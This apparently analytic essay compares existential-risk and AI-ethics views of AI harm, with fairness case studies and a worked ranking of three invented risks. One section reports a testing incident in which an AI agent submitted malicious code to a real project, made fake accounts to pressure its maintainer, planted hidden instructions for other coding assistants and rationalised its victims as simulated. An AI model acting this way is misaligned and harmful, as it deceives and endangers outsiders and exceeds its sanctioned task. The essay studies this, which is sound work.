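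An evaluation has little effect unless somebody must act on the result. Company safety policies therefore set thresholds that require specified protections if a model can do a specified dangerous thing. But companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argues that a company has far more influence on its rivals' safety practices if it is at the frontier, which may be true but also gives a company a reason never to stop first.

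Limits and pauses are meant for when capabilities advance faster than alignment. They have moved closer to the industry mainstream this year. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some training to improve safety after a run of incidents, and that several researchers and industry leaders now want slower development soon.

### From paperclips to a software maintainer

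Until recently, the case for loss of control rested mostly on thought experiments. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI agents could hack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which records 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs.

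In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this was an honest mistake. During long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's record of its work with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer.

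After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples. It often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, but a human programmer who uses an AI assistant would be equally likely to have such a file. Every clearly invalid reason favoured carrying on, which the researchers call a form of "motivated reasoning".

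Eight models also went through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model exceeded 8%, and two never tried. Astra's results are hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Anthropic's later models behaved much better but also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so they may be better aligned or just better at recognising a test.

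This evidence supports part of the old argument. Mythos 5 deceived a stranger without being asked to, as a step towards an assigned goal, as instrumental convergence would suggest. Its good answers to direct questions did not predict its conduct. But Järviniemi and colleagues think the likely motive was finishing the task, and they report no sign of a wish for survival or power. A paperclip maximiser would know its victims were real and kill them anyway, whereas Mythos 5 produced bad reasons for thinking its own victims were not real. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to the word "rogue" as unhelpful anthropomorphism.

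This incident is also very far from a catastrophe. The attack failed, and in one simulated run the model gave up on creating an account partly because of a captcha. The experiments covered only hacking tasks. In its *Incident Report*, UK AISI describes the test conditions as deliberately permissive, and an impact assessor might reasonably ask who approved them. But Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles. If such obstacles are what restrains models, attacks could become more common as models get better at overcoming them.

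### A low risk for the time being

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its reasons include that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment would very likely have been noticed. It also acknowledges limitations, including that capabilities might change suddenly with scale and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

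Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good enough. They found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

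These conclusions are consistent with the AISI results, because a model can have a serious alignment failure and still pose little risk of catastrophe if it is too weak to cause one. This reassurance will no longer hold once models become capable enough, which METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests could happen quickly. The review too judged the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July to be low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

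The October review relied on thin evidence, since Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Their review offers informed criticism of the company's argument but does not independently measure the risk.

### Probabilities without a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Insurers know the base rate of house fires, but no one has built superintelligent AI, so critics say any probability of extinction from it is a guess. Experts' estimates do vary widely.

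A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and deal with present harms. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied with a colleague in a letter and developed the argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023). He contends that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

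Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Managers aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the risk closer to one in 100. Like people assessing AI risk, these engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Price concludes that the AI case differs only in degree, and that people have to use rough expert judgement when doing nothing is itself a choice.

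The difference in degree is large, because the engineers had designed the rocket and could examine seals from earlier flights. Price advises listening to experts, but he accepts that major figures in the field disagree. People who already fear AI are also more likely to become experts on its dangers.

He also answers the objection known as Pascal's mugging, that his principle would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster. He replies that the claimed probabilities for AI are far from tiny. This reply depends on the same expert estimates that the base-rate objection challenges.

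Price's principle is most convincing as a case for investigation. If a precaution would certainly work, it is worth taking when the probability of the disaster exceeds what is given up for it divided by the loss it prevents. If the disaster would kill 8 billion people, a research programme that uses money which could have saved 8,000 people is worthwhile if the probability is above one in a million. A long pause that led to 80 million deaths by delaying new medicines would need a probability above one in 100. Someone can therefore consistently find the case for the research overwhelming and the case for the pause doubtful.

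The lack of a base rate also doesn't justify confidence that AI is safe. Ten years without a catastrophe would be statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an annual risk as high as 26%. Human extinction could also never appear in the record, because no one would be left to observe it.

A better reply to the objection is to divide the probability into parts that researchers can study:

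P(catastrophe) = P(attempt) × P(nobody stops it, given an attempt) × P(permanent damage, given that nobody stops it)

"Attempt" here means any action by an AI system that could lead to catastrophe, whatever the reason. The AISI experiments bear on the first term, but they only show much less serious misbehavior in artificial conditions. METR's reviews bear on the second, because a model with limited capabilities is easier to stop. The third still rests almost entirely on argument.

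Cotra takes loss-of-control risk seriously but describes the science of it as being at an early stage. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. She wants evidence about risk to be public so that people can develop standards for judging it. Much of that evidence now belongs to the companies whose products it concerns.

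## AI ethics texts: AI as an exercise of power over people

AI ethicists usually start from people whom an automated system has already hurt, whereas existential risk researchers start from a possible future catastrophe. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar et al., 2022) describes Brian Russell, one of more than 20,000 people whom Michigan's MIDAS software wrongly flagged for unemployment fraud. He filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. An AI ethicist would ask why the software made so many mistakes, but also why officials could act on them for so long and what Russell could have done about it.

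### What counts as a harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani et al., 2022) defines harms as the adverse experiences that result from a system's deployment and operation. The harms are sociotechnical because they come from the technology combined with the distribution of power around it. The paper sorts the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks into five types.

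| Type of harm | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system repeats unjust beliefs about social groups | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women |
| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities or resources | Recruitment software ranks men's CVs above other people's |
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
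| Interpersonal | Technology damages relationships or a person's control over her life | A man uses an app to interfere with his former partner's car |
| Societal | Systems damage institutions, culture, the economy or the environment | Companies collect data unethically or worsen working conditions |

The first three types cover unequal treatment. The interpersonal type includes loss of recourse, because people lose more control to automated sorting when they cannot contest the result. The societal type includes the extraction of data and labour, and growing economic power imbalances. "Loss of control" here means something like a photo app showing someone a picture of their dead mother while they are at work, and none of the types covers humanity losing control of AI.

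The taxonomy partly reflects the team's search terms, which included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", so these types were bound to be prominent. Shelby and colleagues also acknowledge that they concentrated on academic work, most of it Eurocentric, and missed much of what community campaigners have said.

The harm an AI system does can depend on the institution using it as well as on the system itself. British police use facial recognition software to compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photos. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. They raised the confidence score required for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share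 of searches producing a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, police forces complained about losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the next month. Their decisions lowered and then raised the risk to innocent people, although the software stayed the same.

The size of that risk is uncertain. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that, at one of the lower settings, the false-match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The government says trained officers review every result, and by November 2025 police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. Nobody knows how many people the police questioned by mistake. The lost leads also matter, because some would have been correct and the victims of those crimes may have had little power themselves.

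### Two founding studies

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels faces as male or female. Light-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two existing test sets, so the researchers built a more balanced one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final skin-type label for each face on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. These are the error rates from spring 2017.

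| Group | Share of faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The overall error rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the faces. For Microsoft,

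0.213 × 20.8% + 0.250 × 6.0% + 0.233 × 1.7% + 0.303 × 0.0% = 6.3%

Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of a 2015 US government test set. On that set, the same error rates for each group would average out to 2.2% overall. A company could therefore have advertised almost 98% accuracy for a product that misclassified a fifth of darker-skinned women.

Photographs from some African parliaments were of lower quality than the European ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, because its portraits were good and its members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker women there but made no errors on the other groups. They cautioned that skin colour might not be the direct cause, since it could be correlated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

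All three companies released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results. By August 2018 the gap in accuracy between the groups Microsoft's product classified best and worst had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5, and IBM's gap had fallen from 34.4 to 16.7. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found that Microsoft's and Amazon's classifiers were generally more accurate than the 2017 products but still did worst on African-American women. The cause of these differences remained unsettled, and *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites an analysis in which skin type had hardly any effect.

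Guessing someone's gender is also a different task from recognising who they are, and it is mistakes in recognition that can lead to a wrongful arrest. But *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) notes that the US standards agency later found that false-match rates in face recognition differed between groups by orders of magnitude.

The other study concerns software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of need. Suppose two people are equally ill, but one gets regular treatment costing $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and receives only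 $6,000 worth of care. The software could predict both bills perfectly and still rank the second person as healthier. Black patients were more often in that position. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the bias would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A simple accuracy check would have missed this because, as *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the software predicted costs equally well for both races. The mistake was the choice of what to predict, which *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls label bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a method for finding such errors, which worked on a sample of 1,024 patients, only 3% of the available data. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible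 AI in healthcare* notes that the original finding, though well known, came from one algorithm at one academic medical centre and may not apply elsewhere.

### Whose harm comes first

AI ethicists generally prioritize documented harms over predicted ones. Raji and colleagues based their argument on 283 technological failures between 2012 and 2021, selected from a repository of more than 800 incidents and controversies. This method, like the epidemiologist's attributable fraction, leaves out extinction no matter how probable it is.

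The community also gives extra weight to harm that falls on people with little power. Bristow and colleagues describe its values as prioritarian or egalitarian. If h is the harm to each person, a utilitarian minimises the plain sum, while a prioritarian first multiplies each harm by a weight w that is larger for people who are worse off:

utilitarian total = h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ

prioritarian total = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

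Suppose one program lowers the well-being of 1,000 comfortable people by one unit each, and another lowers the well-being of 50 welfare claimants by ten units each. The total losses are 1,000 and 500, so a utilitarian would fix the first program before the second. If the claimants' losses are given a weight of three, the second total becomes 1,500 and the order reverses. This weight is additional, because the units already account for $100 being a greater loss to a poor family.

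An egalitarian also objects to the gap between people, and so would have to see some improvement if Microsoft had closed its gap by making its software worse for lighter-skinned men. A prioritarian would see none, since nobody would be better off. Buolamwini and Gebru wanted the gaps closed by improving the software, especially for darker-skinned women.

Prioritising documented harm can conflict with prioritising the least powerful, because people without lawyers, journalists or researchers nearby are the least likely to have their injuries recorded. Shelby and colleagues tried to correct for this by prioritising, where possible, harms that marginalised communities had themselves described, but they could only use descriptions that had appeared in the literature.

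Extinction would kill the least powerful along with everyone else, so prioritarian and egalitarian values give no reason to dismiss it. An AI ethicist who put the chance of extinction at 5% would have strong reasons to work on preventing it. AI ethicists' disagreement with existential risk researchers therefore depends heavily on whether they believe the researchers' estimates and trust the people making them.

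### Remedies, from documents to refusal

Documentation means publishing what a system is for, what data it uses and how well it works for each group. In 2017 none of the three companies in *Gender Shades* reported results on existing gender tests in its documentation. Governments now publish more, but often late or with little detail. Canada's federal AI register gives little detail, and the British government published test results for the police facial recognition software in December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs knew about the bias. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it earlier, despite its regular contact with the police and the Home Office.

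Independent audit lets outsiders check what developers and users claim. It has become fairly routine in British policing. The National Physical Laboratory tested the database software (NPL (2025)) and then a system for live cameras (NPL (2026)). But public bodies commissioned both tests, and the police went back to the more biased setting despite the laboratory's first warning. Audits can also test the wrong thing. Raji and colleagues complain that audits of hiring software mostly check whether the selection rate for protected groups is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group (a lottery would usually pass this test), and rarely check whether the software can identify good employees.

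Participation, which gives affected people a say in whether and how an institution uses a system, may be the least developed remedy. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA method includes participation, but the method is voluntary. Bristow and colleagues mention public forums on AI that OpenAI and Meta have supported. A company that pays for a forum can usually choose the questions, which limits how much power the company gives up.

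Legal recourse matters most after the other safeguards have failed. When Idaho cut support for people with developmental disabilities, it refused to explain its formula, calling it a trade secret. A court ordered the state to disclose the formula, which revealed that its developers had discarded two-thirds of their records because of errors. Raji and colleagues also recommend consumer protection law, which lets the US Federal Trade Commission act against misleading product claims without proving intent to deceive. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how an automated credit assessment used their data. Shaun Thompson is suing London's police after facial recognition cameras misidentified him. He says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was.

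Refusal means not building a system at all. Raji and colleagues think some tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face, are impossible because the face doesn't contain the information. Other systems might be objectionable even if they worked. A perfect gender classifier, for example, would still deny people the chance to state their own gender, which Shelby and colleagues count as a representational harm. Since February 2025 the EU has banned several uses of AI, including most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Britain has instead chosen to buy a new algorithm for police searches and keep using the old one until the replacement is ready. Refusal resembles the pause that some existential risk researchers want, but it usually applies to a particular use of AI rather than to the capabilities of models.

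### The case against the existential risk frame

AI ethicists have three main objections to talk of extinction, besides the complaint that it distracts from present harms. One is that AI may not work well enough to pose such a risk. Raji and colleagues call fears of losing control of a highly intelligent agent "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can work too well. They criticise their own field for also assuming that AI works. Fairness researchers often ask how much accuracy to give up for equal treatment, but a tool that does not work has no accuracy to give up. Part of this argument now appears in the safety literature. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists product functionality among the risks from malfunctions.

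The functionality argument still applies to much software. Better language models do not make it possible to read criminality from a face or repair Idaho's records. But after Mythos 5's attack on a real software project, the argument no longer gives much reassurance about the most capable models. Raji and colleagues also wrote that people who fear misaligned AI assume the industry can make systems carry out any clearly stated objective. Many safety researchers fear that it can't. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's remark that the leading companies "do not know how to control their AIs". An agent that ignores its instructions also has a functionality problem, so the two communities' concerns are more similar here than they sound.

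Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make the ideological objection in their 2024 article *The TESCREAL bundle*. They trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to eugenics through seven movements whose initials give the article its name: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Häggström, Torres believes that existential risk researchers and people who want to build AI as fast as possible share these roots, so even those now calling for a slowdown would join the race once they thought alignment was solved. Torres, a former longtermist who helped write a history of existential risk research, is one of the few people to have moved between the communities. That experience makes the criticism well informed, but having left the movement may also make it harsher.

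Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works mostly on AI safety, calls the article "grievance archaeology". He also accuses it of cutting off a quotation from Geoffrey Hinton just before Hinton says that bias and discrimination need urgent attention. His more important objection is that rejecting warnings about AI because of their ideological origins would be the genetic fallacy. He complains that critics seldom explain which step of the argument for loss of control is wrong. He would also drop appeals to distant generations from public debate, because the danger to people now alive is reason enough, and this would give ideological critics less to attack. But he concedes that Torres has a point about company leaders who sign warnings about AI and still race to build it.

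Häggström then offers his own psychological explanations. He suggests that AI ethicists have joked about the *Terminator* films so often that they believe their own jokes, and that people used to seeing conflicts between privileged and marginalised groups struggle with a danger that threatens everyone equally. The objection to the ideological critique also applies to these guesses.

The third objection is that warnings about extinction serve AI companies. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) reports that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called a 2023 statement on extinction "openly regulatory interference", aimed at the EU's AI Act. Bristow and colleagues list ways companies could gain. The warnings make the companies' products sound powerful, which attracts investors and staff. Rules that are expensive to comply with may keep out smaller competitors,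 and rules about future systems may not apply to present ones.

A warning can be true even if AI companies profit from it, and many of the people giving it do not work for those companies. Häggström points out that prominent technologists such as the investor Marc Andreessen reject the warnings because they expect them to slow AI down. This counts against the idea that the whole industry benefits, although a leading company might still gain from rules that would hurt Andreessen's investments. AI ethics also has ties to industry. Eight of the eleven people who wrote the taxonomy of sociotechnical harms worked at Google, and Gebru was at Microsoft when *Gender Shades* was published, which found that Microsoft's software made the fewest errors. These ties are a reason to check the work, as the utilities' money was in the nuclear debate, and other researchers have checked it.

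Sætra and Danaher propose that both communities chart their concerns by likelihood and impact, as companies do when planning for chemical spills and long-term business decline. They admit this may not satisfy critics who see the choice of which risks to measure as political. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, has said that people worried about existential risk are not natural allies of those working on present harms. Sætra and Danaher still see a slim chance of tactical cooperation on measures both sides want, such as algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI.

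## Three risks ranked by four yardsticks

Sætra and Danaher's chart of likelihood and impact needs a unit for measuring impact, and the four communities would choose different ones. To show how much the choice matters, this section uses the example of an imaginary country of 50 million people that faces three risks from AI. The country's figures are fictional, though published research gives some idea of which are realistic.

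### The three risks

Risk A is heavy chatbot use among the country's 2 million adolescents, a fifth of whom (400,000) are heavy users. Each year, 10% of the other adolescents have a depressive episode. Heavy use carries a relative risk of 1.3, so 13% of heavy users have one. The extra 3 percentage points account for 12,000 of the country's 212,000 episodes, an attributable fraction of 5.7%.

Health researchers compare depression with death by counting lost healthy years. A year with a condition that takes away a quarter of full health counts as 0.25 of a healthy year lost. If each depressive episode takes away 0.2 of a healthy year, the country loses 2,400 healthy years annually to risk A. *Adolescent anxiety and depression*, a study of 53,894 Dutch secondary school pupils, puts the loss from a full year of depression at 0.26 without suicidal thoughts and 0.30 with them, so 0.2 corresponds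 to an episode of eight or nine months.

The relative risk of 1.3 is probably too high. The raw percentages that Perlis and colleagues report for American adults give a ratio of about 1.24, and nobody knows how much of the difference is caused by AI use. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no association between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI. Students who used it for companionship had slightly more symptoms, and those who used it to search for information had fewer. Nagata and colleagues describe a similar contrast between young adults' use of AI for emotional support and for learning. The true relative risk for chatbot use as a whole could therefore be 1, in which case the estimated harm from risk A would be zero.

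Risk B is software for detecting benefit fraud. It wrongly flags 5% of 80,000 claimants from the ethnic majority (4,000 people) and 15% of 20,000 from a minority (3,000), or 7,000 in all. If stress and lost income take 0.05 healthy years from each of them, the total loss is 350 healthy years.

Risk C is an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each year. Multiplying that by 50 million people gives 5,000 expected deaths a year, although the actual number will be either zero or 50 million. At 40 healthy years per death, the expected loss is 200,000 healthy years annually. The figure of 40 is reasonable, since Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses a projection of American life expectancy that works out at about 44 years per person, some of them in poor health.

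### Four rankings

| Yardstick | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health burden | C (200,000 healthy years) | A (2,400) | B (350) |
| What an impact assessment can reach | B | A | C |
| Expected value | C | A | B |
| Distributive justice | B | A | C |

An epidemiologist who counted only recorded cases would rank A first and B second, and leave C out. Once she multiplies C's deaths by their probability, C's health burden is 83 times A's. Ranking by expected value then gives the same order as ranking by health burden, because both add up losses weighted by probability. But existential risk researchers may also count future people, which would increase C's lead enormously.

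An impact assessment suits B best because one office runs the software for one purpose, and an assessor can test its error rates before launch. The assessor should also estimate what would happen without the software. If caseworkers choosing files by hand would wrongly accuse 4,000 people, the software's effect is 3,000 extra wrongful accusations. An impact assessment would cover A only in part, because each company's form would cover one chatbot and a teenager may use several. It would not cover C, which does not belong to any project.

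B ranks first on distributive justice because minority claimants are 20% of all claimants but 43% of those wrongly accused. If the office reset the software to wrongly flag 7% of each group, it would still accuse 7,000 people and cause the loss of 350 healthy years. The health measure would therefore show no improvement, even though 1,600 fewer minority claimants would be falsely accused. A ranks second because it affects minors, who have little influence over the product. C ranks third because it would kill rich and poor alike, though an AI ethicist could object that a few companies profit from a risk that everybody else bears.

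Giving extra weight to losses among the poor, as a prioritarian would, does not by itself put B above C. The 100,000 claimants would die in the catastrophe too, and their share of C's expected loss is 400 healthy years, more than the 350 they lose to B, so C stays ahead however much weight their losses get. A weight applied only to minority claimants would have to be nearly 3,000 to reverse the order. Someone who puts B first therefore needs a different reason, such as an objection to the gap between the groups or the view that the state wrongs people when it falsely accuses them.

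### The break-even probability

C and A cost the same number of healthy years when

p × 50,000,000 × 40 = 2,400

where p is the annual probability of C. The solution is p = 0.0000012, or 1.2 in a million. Above that, C outranks A on the health measure. The calculation counts no future people and no foreigners. Adding foreigners would make no difference if chatbots harmed teenagers abroad at the same rate. Anyone who ranks A above C on health grounds must either think that the probability is lower than this or refuse to multiply.

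Some conceivable catastrophes fall below the break-even and rank behind depression. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) cites an estimate of a 1 in 100 million chance per year that an asteroid ten kilometres across will hit Earth. Even if such an impact killed everyone, the invented country's expected loss would be only 20 healthy years annually, far less than from A or B.

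*Reducing risks, protecting people* sets out how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, decides which risks people should have to tolerate. Its guideline for a broadly acceptable risk is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death per person per year, which is close to the break-even. Its limit for risks imposed on the public is 1 in 10,000, which is exactly C's level.

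A regulator who considered only individual risk might therefore regard C as just tolerable, but HSE has a separate test for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Fifty deaths at that frequency average one death per century, whereas C averages 5,000 deaths a year. HSE warns against applying this test directly to other types of hazard, but the test shows that HSE considers more than individual risk.

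### Changing the inputs

The two least certain inputs are A's relative risk and C's probability. This table shows whether A or C causes the greater loss of healthy years as these inputs vary.

| Annual probability of C | Healthy years lost to C | If A's relative risk is 1.1 (800 lost) | If it is 1.3 (2,400 lost) | If it is 2 (8,000 lost) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 20 | A | A | A |
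| 1 in a million | 2,000 | C | A | A |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | C | C | C |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | C | C | C |

If C's probability is 1 in 10,000, no relative risk could put A ahead of C. Even if every heavy user became depressed, the 360,000 extra episodes would mean a loss of only 72,000 healthy years. The relative risk affects the order of A and C only when C's probability is around one in a million. A's lead over B is less secure, because B causes the larger loss if the relative risk is below about 1.04. B ranks first by reach and by justice whatever the relative risk or C's probability.

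Most published forecasts for AI are above the break-even if the risk is the same every year. The sceptical group in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. That is about 16 in a million per year, or 13 times the break-even, though an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. If such a catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the expected deaths would equal those from C at 27 and 140 in a million per year. C's invented risk of 100 in a million lies between these two figures.

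Some people's estimates are much lower. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the 5th percentile of extinction forecasts in a 2022 tournament was about one in a million for the whole period to 2100, excluding seven people who answered zero. That is roughly a hundredth of the break-even probability, so someone who believed it could rank teenage depression above extinction without contradicting themselves.

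### Whether anyone can estimate the probability

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that there are only three ways to justify an estimate of existential risk to a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI. Past cases provide no base rate. Theory can help estimate the risk from asteroids, which obey known physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and governance. The third way is personal judgement, which would need a track record.

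A forecaster's track record is little help in judging her estimates of probabilities as low as the break-even. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they forecast, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, the more accurate forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better. Someone who mistook a one-in-a-million risk for 1% would overstate C's burden ten-thousandfold, and nobody could tell from her record.

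*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends forecasts as a way to find out who predicts AI progress accurately. That works for events that happen often enough to check the forecasts. A better reply may be that policymakers don't need a precise figure for C because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, it is often enough to know that a risk exceeds some low value. The lack of a base rate is no reason to be sure that C is below 1.2 in a million. But placing it above that takes some evidence for the particular danger, such as the AISI experiments, and people will disagree about how strong that evidence is.

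This disagreement is mostly substantive. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change the views of specialists or generalist forecasters. Part of the disagreement is institutional, because an epidemiologist's training and tools require cases. Part is about scope. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using these probabilities in public policy, where the state must justify its decisions to the people who bear the consequences, but they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Their objection therefore does not apply to a donor who spends her own money on a guess.

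### Whether expected value may decide

Physicists had a version of this argument 25 years ago. Some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this was below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population of 6 billion, which gave at most 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at the European laboratory CERN called the multiplication "absurd".

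Kent's figure was an upper bound, and he accepted that the true risk might be zero. He argued that a bound can reassure people only if they would accept a risk of that size. A second group of physicists first said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised the remark, they withdrew it and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. They held the same jobs when they changed their position, which suggests that the original remark did not reflect a firm belief about how to weigh catastrophes. Kent also worried that the institutions running such experiments choose the scientists who judge their safety.

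Rejecting expected value can make C either less or more important. The panel leader's objection would make it less important. Kent thinks society should be averse to risk and treat a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. C would then deserve more weight than 5,000 deaths. Shulman and Thornley accept expected value for people alive today, but they think governments should not base policy on the loss of future generations, because that could justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept such sacrifices.

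Government agencies already use expected value for ordinary dangers. Shulman and Thornley cite the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, which valued slightly reducing many people's risk of death at $11.8 million for each life saved on average. An official who accepts expected value for road safety but not for C may be objecting to the estimate of C's probability. If she would still object when that probability was as well established as the rate of car crashes, she disagrees about more than the estimate.

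People who agree to use expected value can still disagree about where to spend money, because risks also differ in tractability. Suppose content filters would cut A's harm by a fifth, saving 480 healthy years. The same money spent on C would save as many if it lowered C's probability by 0.24%, from 100 in a million to 99.76. Researchers could test the filters in a randomised trial, but nobody could detect such a small change in C's probability. Public health officials and existential risk donors could therefore agree on all three burdens and still spend their money differently, because officials' institutions usually require them to show results.

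### Whether totals can outweigh rights

Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that contractualism is largely incompatible with longtermism, the view that the far future should be a main concern. Contractualism is a moral theory concerned with what people can justify to each person their actions affect, rather than with how much good they do in total. It can also change the ranking of risks to people alive now. These are the expected losses per person in one year.

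| Person and risk | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Minority claimant, from B | 15% × 0.05 years | 2.7 days |
| Adolescent heavy user, from A | 3% × 0.2 years | 2.2 days |
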